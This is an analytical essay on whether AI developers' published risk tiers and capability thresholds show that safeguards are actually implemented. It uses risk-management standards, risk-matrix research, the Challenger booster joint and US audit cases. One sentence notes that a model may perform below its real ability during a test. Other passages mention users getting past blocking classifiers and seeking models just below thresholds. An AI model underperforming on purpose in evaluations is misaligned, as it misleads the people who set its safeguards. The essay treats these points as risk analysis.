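# Whether published risk tiers can substitute for implemented AI safeguards

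## What risk tiers, risk acceptance and residual risk are

A risk tier is a rank that an organisation gives to a risk, an activity or a product, and the rank determines what the organisation must do about it. Organisations commonly rank risks when they can't afford to deal with all of them. They put controls on the highest-ranked risks and accept the lower ones, more or less formally. Since 2023, AI developers have adopted a version of this practice, publishing tiers of model capability or risk and stating which safeguards each tier requires. A safeguard, called a control in general risk management, is a working measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter on a model's answers, a monitor, or a limit on who may use the model.

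The practice raises two questions. Is an organisation protected if it accepts its lower-ranked risks and leaves them without controls? And when a developer publishes a tier, does that show that the matching safeguard exists? Risk managers already have most of the terms needed to discuss these questions, but the terms need care because several can describe either a planned safeguard or a working one.

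### Risk before and after safeguards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a family of risk standards built around the ISO 31000 guideline, with terms defined in ISO 31073. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces those definitions unchanged. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and the level of a risk as the combination of its consequences and their likelihood. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines exposure as the total loss from an event multiplied by the event's probability.

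Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards are counted. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* defines it as the risk to an entity in the absence of any direct or focused action by management to alter its severity. The ISO dictionary has no entry for the term. One reason to be wary of it is that almost every organisation has already acted on its risks, so an inherent-risk figure usually describes a situation nobody has observed. Quinn and colleagues mostly prefer "current risk", meaning risk that management has at least partly addressed.

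ISO defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment and adds that it can include risk nobody has identified. NIST's entry for *residual risk* gives three definitions. Two describe the risk left after an organisation has applied its security measures or controls. The third is the risk that remains after responses "have been documented and performed". The word "performed" matters most for the question about published tiers, because a response that has only been documented does not reduce the risk.

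In practice, organisations can easily record a planned reduction in risk as one they have already achieved. They keep their risks in a risk register, a table with one line per risk, and Quinn and colleagues advise them to consider both existing and planned controls when they estimate likelihood and impact. Once staff have chosen a response, they revise the estimate and enter the lower figure as residual risk. The same guidance calls for a competent assessor to confirm that the controls work, and it uses a separate term, target residual risk, for the level the organisation would like to reach. But if staff enter the residual risk when they choose the response, before anyone has installed the controls, the figure they record is actually a target. A reader of the register cannot tell whether the figure reflects working controls or planned ones without asking which are in place.

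### The four treatments

An organisation can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. ISO's longer list separates removing the source of a risk from changing its likelihood or consequences, and includes taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. For harmful risks, the four responses are enough. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) works through a hypothetical example of each of the four.

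A manufacturer estimates a 37% chance that an outsider will reach its control systems over the internet and spoil its output. The loss would be $1 million, so the exposure is $370,000. To *avoid* the risk, the board forbids any connection between those systems and another network, and the company gives up remote maintenance.

A company can *transfer* risk by buying insurance. Suppose a natural disaster has a 10% chance of cutting the company's communication lines and causing a $1.5 million loss, which is an exposure of $150,000. The insurance also costs $150,000 a year. It reimburses some direct losses but does not help the customers who could not get through.

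A company can also *reduce* a risk, which NIST calls mitigating it. The managers of the same company reconsider the same risk and decide to bury the overhead cables for $250,000. That is more than one year's exposure, but the company pays it only once and the protection lasts.

In one example of risk acceptance, someone might steal a computer from a reception area that is often unattended. The likelihood is 75% and the loss is $2,000, so the exposure is $1,500. The computer's owner confirms that it holds nothing confidential and accepts the risk.

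An organisation can avoid a risk by removing a connection, transfer it by buying insurance, or reduce it by burying a cable. Accepting a risk involves no such change, so the residual risk equals the risk that already existed. A computer, for example, is as likely to disappear after the decision as before it. If acceptance protects an organisation at all, it is because someone correctly judged that the organisation could bear the loss.

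### What makes acceptance a decision

ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and makes accepted risks subject to monitoring and review. NIST rules out ignoring a risk, because that amounts to passive acceptance. Even where no treatment is practical yet, NIST wants a clear plan for remedying the situation and an entry in the organisation's risk reports. Together, the ISO and NIST texts support four conditions that separate acceptance from neglect: a named owner, a written reason, a limit and a review date.

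The named owner of a risk also needs the authority to manage it. ISO's definition of a risk owner includes both accountability and authority. In US federal practice, an official whom NIST calls the *authorizing official* formally assumes responsibility for operating an information system at an acceptable level of risk. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* requires a senior official to determine whether the risk is acceptable, to ensure accountability. The usual failure is that managers too far down the hierarchy accept the risk. NIST observes that many cybersecurity incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that lower levels of management were accepting serious risks.

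A written reason lets someone else check the decision later, which is impossible if the entry reads only "low". In the stolen-computer case, the register cites a dated memo from a named person, and the risk was accepted because the computer holds no confidential information. If a colleague later copies customer files onto it, that reason no longer holds and the acceptance should lapse.

The limit is the amount of risk the organisation has agreed to bear. Quinn and colleagues give the example of an email service that must not go down for more than five minutes during core hours. Without a limit, an acceptance can be stretched to cover anything that happens afterwards. Some limits come from outside the organisation, and no risk owner can waive them. In NIST's example, a manager thinks that keeping customers' pharmaceutical records on an unencrypted laptop is an acceptably low risk, but the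 manager is wrong because consumer and health-privacy rules forbid it. The example also shows a gap in ISO's general definition, which measures risk against the organisation's objectives. Much of the harm here could fall on the customers, who did not accept the risk.

Quinn and colleagues include the date of the next expected assessment in the detailed record for each risk. The date matters because some risks are accepted only temporarily. NIST notes that owners may accept some risks near the end of a financial quarter to cut expenses and raise profit, although they would treat the same risks fully in better times. If nobody sets a date to review that decision, the temporary acceptance becomes permanent by default.

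If an organisation cannot treat an unacceptable risk within the reporting period, NIST considers it to have implicitly accepted the risk and, at least temporarily, widened its own tolerance. Depending on the date of a planned mitigation, NIST would have private companies record the risk in the register as accepted. By that reasoning, a developer that runs a model today and promises the safeguard for next spring has accepted the risk until then, whether or not anyone signed off on it.

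### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and which safeguards it will apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first company policy followed that September. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Developers began adopting these policies voluntarily. According to METR, all twelve policies include safeguards on the use of deployed models, and nine include capability thresholds.

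A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Evaluators can test this without knowing who will use the model or what filters will surround it. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures", which in the older vocabulary is inherent risk.

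A risk level depends on more than capability. Suppose a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its developer could restrict it to a dozen vetted researchers, release it to the public with a filter, or release it to the public without one. The capability and the tier are the same in all three cases, but the expected harm differs. Developers' wording can obscure this difference. Microsoft's framework, for example, sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical "risk" levels.

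*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks that five developers had in force in 2025 with international risk standards, and found that the thresholds connect to risk only implicitly. The frameworks often did not explicitly map a threshold to a likelihood or a consequence, and it was unclear whether tiers with similar names stood for similar levels of risk. In aviation, by contrast, the criterion for catastrophic failures is a frequency, fewer than one per billion flight hours, so an engineer can in principle show that a design misses it. Some of the frameworks considered more than capability. Meta's included an assessment of the risk remaining after safeguards, and Microsoft's compared evaluations from before and after them. As a rule, though, a reader can learn from a published tier only how dangerous a model might be without safeguards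 and which safeguards its developer intends to use. Showing that the developer has implemented them takes separate evidence.

### From a promised safeguard to an effective one

A safeguard is *promised* when its owner has committed to it, *built* when it exists and could be switched on, *running* when it operates on live activity, and *effective* when it stops the harm it is meant to stop.

Software patching is a simple example of these states. In another of NIST's hypothetical cases, a company ranks security flaws by severity and sets a deadline for patching each rank (14 days for critical flaws, 30 for high, 90 for medium and 120 for low). This is a tier system in which even the lowest rank gets a patch. But setting deadlines doesn't fix the flaws. Engineers still have to test each patch and install it across the company's machines, and the patch then has to stop attackers who try to exploit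 the flaw. NIST therefore pairs the deadlines with measurements, such as the average time to patch and the number of incidents that exploited flaws the company should already have patched.

The same sequence applies to a blocking classifier, a separate model that reads an AI system's inputs and outputs and stops those it classifies as dangerous. A developer can name a classifier in a framework before training it, train it but leave it off some products, or run it on every product and find that a patient user can get past it. An update or a configuration error can also return a running safeguard to the stage where it is built but not in use.

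General definitions do not always distinguish a published policy from an implemented safeguard. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text of the ISO dictionary, a "policy" can count as a risk control, as can a device or practice, so a published framework might itself qualify. But the definition requires a control to maintain or modify risk, and a note warns that controls do not always have the intended effect. A policy can maintain or modify risk only through what people do because of it.

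A simple formula shows how much depends on the later states:

Residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

Coverage is the share of relevant activity on which the safeguard runs. Effectiveness is the share of harm it prevents where it runs. If the expected loss before safeguards is $1 million a year, coverage is 90% and effectiveness is 80%, the safeguard removes 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the expected loss, and $280,000 remains. Of this, $100,000 comes from the 10% of activity on which the safeguard does not run, and $180,000 comes from harm it fails to prevent where it does run. If coverage is zero, the full $1 million remains, regardless of what the organisation has published.

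| State of the safeguard | Coverage | Effectiveness | Expected yearly loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | 0% | none yet | $1,000,000 |
| Built, switched off | 0% | 80% in tests | $1,000,000 |
| Running, never tested | 90% | unknown | between $100,000 and $1,000,000 |
| Running and effective | 90% | 80% | $280,000 |

An organisation that can prove its safeguard is running, but has not tested how well it works, can estimate the residual risk only to within a range whose top is ten times its bottom.

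Nobody can honestly put a dollar figure on the first term for a catastrophe, but the same safeguard would still leave 28% of the risk in place, because that proportion doesn't depend on the size of the loss. The formula also assumes that harm is spread evenly over covered and uncovered activity. This assumption is a problem for deliberate misuse, because people who want to cause harm look for the gap. If half of the $1 million expected loss came through the uncovered tenth of activity, the safeguard would prevent $400,000 (80% of the other half) and leave $600,000, although the developer could still truthfully report 90% coverage and 80% effectiveness.

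## What theory says about leaving lower-ranked risks without controls

### The case for acceptance

If a control costs $100,000 a year and cuts an organisation's expected loss by $20,000 a year, buying it leaves the organisation $80,000 a year worse off, and the same money might have prevented a much larger loss. This is the core of the argument for accepting lower-ranked risks, and it is a good argument. An organisation that insists on treating every risk will probably run out of money before it reaches the lowest-ranked ones.

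Staff attention is limited too. In guidance for its inspectors, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says employers need only consider hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. It reasons that dealing formally with every hazard on their premises would be an excessive and largely useless burden.

Controls can also create risks. HSE gives the example of a scaffold fan, a structure that protects passers-by from falling objects. Scaffolders have to work at height to put it up, and if the risk to them is greater than the risk to the people below, even when both are properly controlled, the builder should leave the fan off. Eliminating a risk entirely requires stopping the activity that causes it, and stopping it may do more harm than the risk did. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) points out that electricity kills a number of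 people every year but saves many more by heating homes and running life-support machines.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law has a version of this argument that deliberately favours safety. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. The court held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Specialists call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

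Under ALARP, a control can be left out only if it costs far more than it saves, whereas in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, costing slightly more is enough. In the extreme examples in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate to spare five employees bruised knees, but obviously proportionate to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

There is no formula for the cases in between. HSE reports some rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. An employer may have to spend up to about three times the benefits where the risk is to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The $100,000 control costs five times what it saves. On these figures, an employer could refuse it if it protected workers, but would have to buy it if it protected members of the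 public who faced a high risk. So whether the control is a waste depends on who is at risk and how large their risk already is. Lord Mance criticised the test in the lead judgment of a later appeal, *Baker*, according to SHP, a British health and safety magazine.

HSE also sorts risks into three bands. It normally rules out an activity, whatever its benefits, if a worker's chance of dying from it exceeds about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It calls risks below about 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" and those between these limits "tolerable". HSE treats the figures as guidelines. In June 2025 it was revising its guidance for inspectors but said it did not intend to change the principles.

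HSE considers a risk in the middle band tolerable only if someone has assessed it properly, reduced it as low as reasonably practicable, and kept it under review. Even in the lowest band, employers must take any reasonably practicable measure. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, HSE wants the guard in place however briefly anyone uses the machine. HSE describes the risks in this band as insignificant and *adequately controlled*, and some of them come from hazardous activities that are easy to control.

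ALARP supports refusing an expensive control that achieves little, but not omitting a cheap one because the risk ranks low. HSE's bands measure the risk that remains with controls in place, whereas AI developers' capability thresholds usually describe a model without its safeguards.

### What risk matrices get wrong

Comparing $100,000 with $20,000 requires an estimate of the expected loss. Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, in which every cell has a label such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%).

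Even a two-by-two risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A risk ranks low if both values are under 0.5, high if both are over, and medium otherwise. A risk with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 ranks low, with an expected loss of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. A risk with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.95 ranks medium, but its expected loss is only about 0.05. A manager who treats medium risks and accepts low ones spends money on the smaller risk and leaves one about four times as large without controls.

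The results get worse when likelihood and severity move in opposite directions. Cox considered risks for which the two add up to a constant. If the constant is 0.9, every low-ranked risk has a likelihood between 0.4 and 0.5 and an expected loss above 0.20, while every medium-ranked risk has an expected loss below 0.20. Every low-ranked risk is then larger than every medium-ranked one, and a manager would do better by tossing a coin than by following the ranking, which Cox calls "worse than useless". Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect likelihood and severity to move in opposite directions often, because risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare.

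Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats a more concrete example from Cox's work, based on a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds is at least marginal, so the first leak ranks medium and the second ranks high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

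A better matrix could only partly avoid this. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through Cox's proofs. Cox required that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one, that a small change never move a risk straight from bottom to top, and that risks of equal size get the same label as far as a grid allows. Only one labelling of a three-by-three matrix with three labels meets these requirements. The left column and the bottom row are low, the top right cell is high, and the rest are medium.

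Even the best three-by-three matrix gives a low rank to any risk with a likelihood under one third, however severe it is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.30 and a severity of 0.95 ranks low, although its expected loss is 0.285. One with 0.35 on both scales ranks medium, with an expected loss of 0.12. This happens because risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, which the straight edges of a table's cells can't match.

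These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition under which Cox expected problems, but the matrix still ordered the infections correctly across its categories. The researchers produced a reversal in the ranking only after they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones.

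They did find a different problem in the real data, where the low category contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. This may matter more than the reversals when deciding which risks to accept, because a manager who accepts everything marked low accepts the 3 along with the 0.003. Capability tiers have the same weakness, since a model just below a threshold is in the same tier as models far below the threshold.

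Vatanpour and colleagues would keep risk matrices to start a discussion, provided the result is not treated as the decision. They also describe earlier replies to Cox. Levine proposed logarithmic scales, which spread out risks of very different sizes, while Ball and Watt stressed that allocating money sensibly depends on much more than likelihood and severity. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, prefers simple quantitative models combined with managers' judgement. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a more recent repair that starts from probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard will be. In two experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, found that matrices were not always better than plain text, which casts doubt on the claim that they are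 easy to understand.

### How small risks add up

Even with a perfect ranking, people usually accept risks one at a time, and the combined risk can be much larger than any single one. Suppose an organisation has accepted forty independent risks, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The chance that none of them happens that year is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one is about 33%. Over five years, that rises to about 87%. Each acceptance may have been reasonable, but someone willing to bear a 1% risk might not agree to a 33% one.

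A risk matrix does not show when low risks add up to a larger one. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, lists among the limitations of matrices that users cannot define how many low risks equal a medium one. HSE tells employers to consider the "full picture" and not to look at hazards in isolation.

The 33% figure also assumes that the forty risks are independent. If they all had a single cause, such as one supplier or one administrator's password, the chance of any loss in a year would fall to 1%, but all forty losses would occur together. The average number of losses per year is 0.4 in both cases. If the organisation could survive four losses in a year but not five, the shared cause would make ruin about 200 times more likely.

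| Source of the forty 1% risks | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Forty separate causes | 33% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Half of each risk from a shared cause | 19% | about 1 in 200 |
| One shared cause | 1% | 1 in 100 |

*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list until the money runs out fails to get the most protection when the benefits of different controls are correlated. Suppose a company can afford two controls. Control A would remove $50,000 of expected loss and control B $45,000, but both do it by blocking the same cause. Control C, at the bottom of the list, would remove $20,000 from an unrelated cause. A manager who follows the list buys A and B and removes about $50,000. Buying A and C would have removed $70,000.

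Small weaknesses in different barriers can also multiply the overall risk. For example, an attacker might have to get past three barriers, each of which fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The attacker would then succeed once in 1,000 attempts. Suppose three managers each accept a minor weakness in a different barrier, raising its failure rate to 30%. Each manager assumes that the other two barriers still fail only 10% of the time, and calculates that the attacker will succeed three times in 1,000. Their arithmetic is correct, but each calculation leaves out the weaknesses the other two managers accepted. With all three barriers weakened, the actual rate is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 27 in 1,000.

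### When someone is looking for the gap

All the calculations so far use a fixed rate of harm. That is reasonable for storms and worn-out parts, but it's a poor model of someone who wants to cause harm, because they can respond to the defences.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who understands the ranking avoids the top two, since the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, since they may be too hard, and picks the middle one. The attacks the experts ranked as most likely then have no chance of happening, even if the experts are perfectly trained and unbiased. Another attacker might attempt whatever the defender's analysis rates as most likely to succeed, in which case the experts would have done just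 as well with a random ranking.

Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded and nobody had prepared. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. An attacker who knew only these figures would choose B, so under a conventional analysis the defender should protect heavily against B and leave A uncovered.

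But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise, the attacker switches to A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average (60% of 900,000), while light protection against both saves 576,000 because it also helps when the attacker switches. The conventional answer is right if the attacker can't learn much beforehand, but the defender often won't know which situation applies.

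Other security research also treats attackers as adapting to defences. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy's method in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (2007) accounts for adversaries' tendency to change their preferences as defenders invest. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

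This is also why average coverage, as used in the residual-risk formula, can overstate protection. A filter on 90% of the routes into a system prevents almost none of the harm from an attacker who knows where the other 10% are. An attacker who doesn't know, and tries ten routes at random, has a 65% chance of finding at least one without a filter. A public tier system may even help with the search, because a person seeking dangerous assistance can look for a capable model that its developer has placed just below the tier where strong safeguards begin.

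A serious objection is that nobody can cover every risk. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* argues that attacks can take too many forms for anyone to defend against all of them, and that conventional analysis still has a role in assessing adversaries' capabilities, weak points and possible consequences. I think the two positions are compatible, or nearly so. Defenders have to leave some gaps, but they should choose them by asking what an attacker could achieve through each one. A low estimate of how often people have used a gap in the past is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve through it.

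### Ranking errors and rare, severe losses

A risk can also land in the wrong tier because somebody measured it badly. Cox found that different users of a risk matrix may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Raters also sometimes have a reason to prefer one answer. According to Krisper, moving a borderline hazard from the strictest class in the car industry's safety standard to the one below it can halve the development effort. Krisper also notes that the standard only loosely separates situations that arise "a few times a year" from those that arise "once a month or more often".

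AI developers place a model in a tier largely by testing what it can do, and these tests are more likely to understate a dangerous ability than to overstate it. Evaluators see only what the model does with the prompts, tools and time they give it. A determined user may find better prompts or tools, or spend more time, and a model may also perform below its real ability during a test.

Suppose that 30% of the models a developer tests have crossed the threshold for a higher risk tier, and that the tests miss one in five of those but produce no false alarms. Out of 100 models, 24 go into the higher tier and 76 into the lower one. Six of those 76, or about 8%, belong in the higher tier, and if the lower tier requires no safeguards, those six have none. The developer may not notice that it ranked a model too low until someone misuses it, whereas ranking a model too high is easier to notice because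 the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards and users complain.

HSE cautions that uncertainty is generally greatest for events that are unlikely but have severe consequences. It also argues for a larger margin of safety as risks grow, because an imprecise estimate of a larger risk can lead to more unexpected deaths and injuries.

Even an accurate expected loss doesn't show how severe the loss could be or who would bear it. A 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $100,000. A company worth $1 billion can absorb the $1 million loss, but the $10 billion loss would destroy it and leave other people to bear the remaining $9 billion. Since the company can lose no more than it is worth, its own expected loss from the rarer event is only $10,000. It would therefore lose money by spending $50,000 on a control that removes this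 risk entirely, even though the control would prevent $100,000 in expected losses overall.

HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, rather than relying on average deaths. It proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that kills exactly 50 people causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A thousand British construction workers, at the 1999/2000 fatality rate, would suffer nearly five times as many deaths on average, yet each worker's risk would fall within the tolerable band. HSE also holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are.

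### When acceptance without controls is adequate

Accepting a risk without controls can be adequate protection, but a low rank is not enough to establish it. Besides the owner, written reason, limit and review date that make acceptance a real decision, the risk should meet these conditions:

1. The expected loss is still small at the pessimistic end of the estimate, including the possibility that someone put the risk in the wrong tier.
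2. The people who would suffer the worst plausible loss could recover from it, whether or not they belong to the organisation.
3. The total of all accepted risks stays within a limit that someone has set, after allowing for shared causes and for weaknesses that line up.
4. An adversary who knew about the gap could not do serious harm through it.
5. Every remaining control would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent.

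The unattended reception computer from the previous section could meet all five conditions. Losing it would cost $2,000, it holds nothing confidential, and a thief gains only a computer, provided it doesn't give access to the company's network. A cheap cable lock might still be worth buying under the fifth condition.

An AI model that falls well short of a dangerous capability, even when skilled evaluators try hard to draw it out, could meet the conditions for leaving that danger without controls. Leaving out controls is much harder to justify for a publicly available model just below a threshold for helping people make biological weapons. A small testing error could mean the model is actually above the threshold, the worst harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and the users of most concern are deliberately looking for a model without safeguards.

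## What happened in other industries that ranked and accepted risks

The theory in the previous section mostly concerns risks that rank too low to get a control. In the best-documented case from spaceflight, however, NASA managers accepted a risk that the agency had given its highest rank.

### The Space Shuttle's booster joint

Each Space Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The second O-ring was the control in this case, a backup if hot gas got past the first. NASA also ranked Shuttle parts in a critical items list by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it ranked the booster joint 1R, meaning that a total failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, but that the first seal had a backup.

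Engineers already had reason to doubt the backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the joint bent open in a 1977 pressure test, although its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. Even the 1980 list entry included a warning that nobody could verify the backup once pressure passed about 40% of the expected maximum. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring no longer worked above that pressure. On 17 December they changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1 and listed the effect of a failure as the loss of the mission, vehicle and crew.

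The Shuttle programme's rules required a subsystem like this to be able to suffer a failure and still complete the mission successfully. The joint no longer met the rule, so NASA needed either a new design or a waiver. Glynn Lunney, the programme manager, approved the change of rank after a telephone conversation with Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project. The Rogers Commission found that Lunney did not convene the board that normally controlled such changes, though the board's representatives did sign the document. L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at NASA headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

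This acceptance had a senior owner and a written reason, but several of the managers involved did not really believe the new rank. Lunney and Mulloy both told the Commission that they had expected the second ring to work except when the parts' dimensions combined badly. Neither the list nor the waiver included that qualification. Some tracking documents at Marshall and Thiokol still gave the joint's rank as 1R long after the change.

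NASA also kept changing the limit on what it would accept. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, yet inspectors found one partly eroded after the second flight. Thiokol then calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and showed in a laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Managers approved further flights on that margin of about 5%. In June 1985, inspectors took apart a joint in a booster's nozzle and found that the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed.

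One of the existing safeguards, a leak test, was making the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the protective putty that later let hot gas reach the ring. Only one of the first nine flights had a damaged seal in the joints between segments, but more than half did after NASA officially doubled the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure to be sure the joint passed its leak test.

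In July 1985 Mulloy responded to the nozzle damage with a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve a problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. He then waived it for every flight that followed. The constraint covered the nozzle joint but not the joints between segments, and the officials above Marshall apparently did not know it existed. In December, Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although its engineers were still working on a solution. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 someone marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

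Thiokol was working on a better joint throughout these months, and by the end of August 1985 it had drawn up 43 possible designs for the joints between segments. Its task force had only eight to ten engineers, however, and in October one manager began a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. The new safeguard had been promised but not built when *Challenger* launched on 28 January 1986. The joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. A joint between segments of the right-hand booster failed, the vehicle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. NASA had ranked the joint correctly for three years, but the crew flew with the same unreliable backup that Ray had objected to in 1977.

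### Severity scores and the flaws attackers use

Software security has the opposite problem, because items near the bottom of the list can also lead to harm. Many companies score each newly published flaw from 0 to 10 for severity and patch the highest-scoring flaws first. Attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws, so a company that rushed to patch everything would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody was going to use. But a severity score measures how much damage an attack could do and is a poor guide to whether anyone will attempt one, so some of the flaws that attackers use fall below a company's cut-off.

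An invented example shows how both points can be true. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws, attackers will eventually use 50 of them, and the company patches the 500 with the highest scores. If 40 of the 50 are in that group, 460 of the patches stopped no attack, and ten flaws that attackers will use remain open. Of the 500 flaws the company accepted, 98% were harmless. That is a good record for the ranking, but the company could still be breached, since an intruder might need only one of the ten.

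A company in this position could patch a low-scoring flaw early whenever it learns that attackers have started using it. It could also give low-scoring flaws a later deadline instead of none, as the company in NIST's patching example did. Either way, the company uses severity scores to decide which flaws to patch first and doesn't treat a low score as permission to leave a flaw open indefinitely.

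### Accepted risks that nobody reviewed

Auditors of US government agencies have examined how organisations record the security risks they accept. Unlike the Rogers Commission, they were not investigating a disaster.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. TIGTA's *Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security Risk-Based Decisions* (2014) found that the IRS kept minimal information about the risks it had accepted and did not require staff to document why they accepted them. Staff could accept a risk through several different processes, so the cybersecurity office responsible for these decisions might not know about some of them. The IRS did not keep the information in one place, so nobody could have added up the accepted risks. IRS officials agreed to record detailed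 justifications and, as TIGTA reported that November, to review them twice a year.

Five years later, the auditors returned to the agency's technology risks. By then, the rules called for staff to reassess accepted risks every quarter. TIGTA's *Information Technology Risks Are Identified, Assessed, and Reported* (2019) found that staff had not done so for 19 of 20 accepted risks that had no mitigation. For 16 of these, the reassessment came, or was due, a year or more after the acceptance. The auditors also read the records of 33 other risks, chosen for their significance, and could not tell whether the IRS was dealing with those risks appropriately. In one case, the whole explanation for closing a risk was "Environments delivered". IRS staff drafted a charter for a risk committee in December 2017, but the committee did not meet until April 2019, during the audit.

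A more recent case concerns the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose systems can hold Social Security numbers and confidential information about the financial firms it supervises. US agencies normally review a system's security before authorising it to operate. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in the *2025 Audit of the CFPB's Information Security Program* that the CFPB was not consistently completing these authorisations. It was using risk acceptance memorandums instead, without a documented analysis of the risks it was accepting.

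The CFPB had relied on such memorandums for years, but it had also lost many of the people who could have done the analysis. At the start of 2025, about 65 people supported its security programme, roughly two thirds of them contractors. The agency then ended or cut funding for contracts covering security monitoring, control testing and programme management. By the end of February, contractors made up only about a quarter of the people who remained. Because a memorandum takes much less work than a security review, it is an attractive substitute when an agency is short of staff, which is also when the agency is least able to judge the risks it is accepting.

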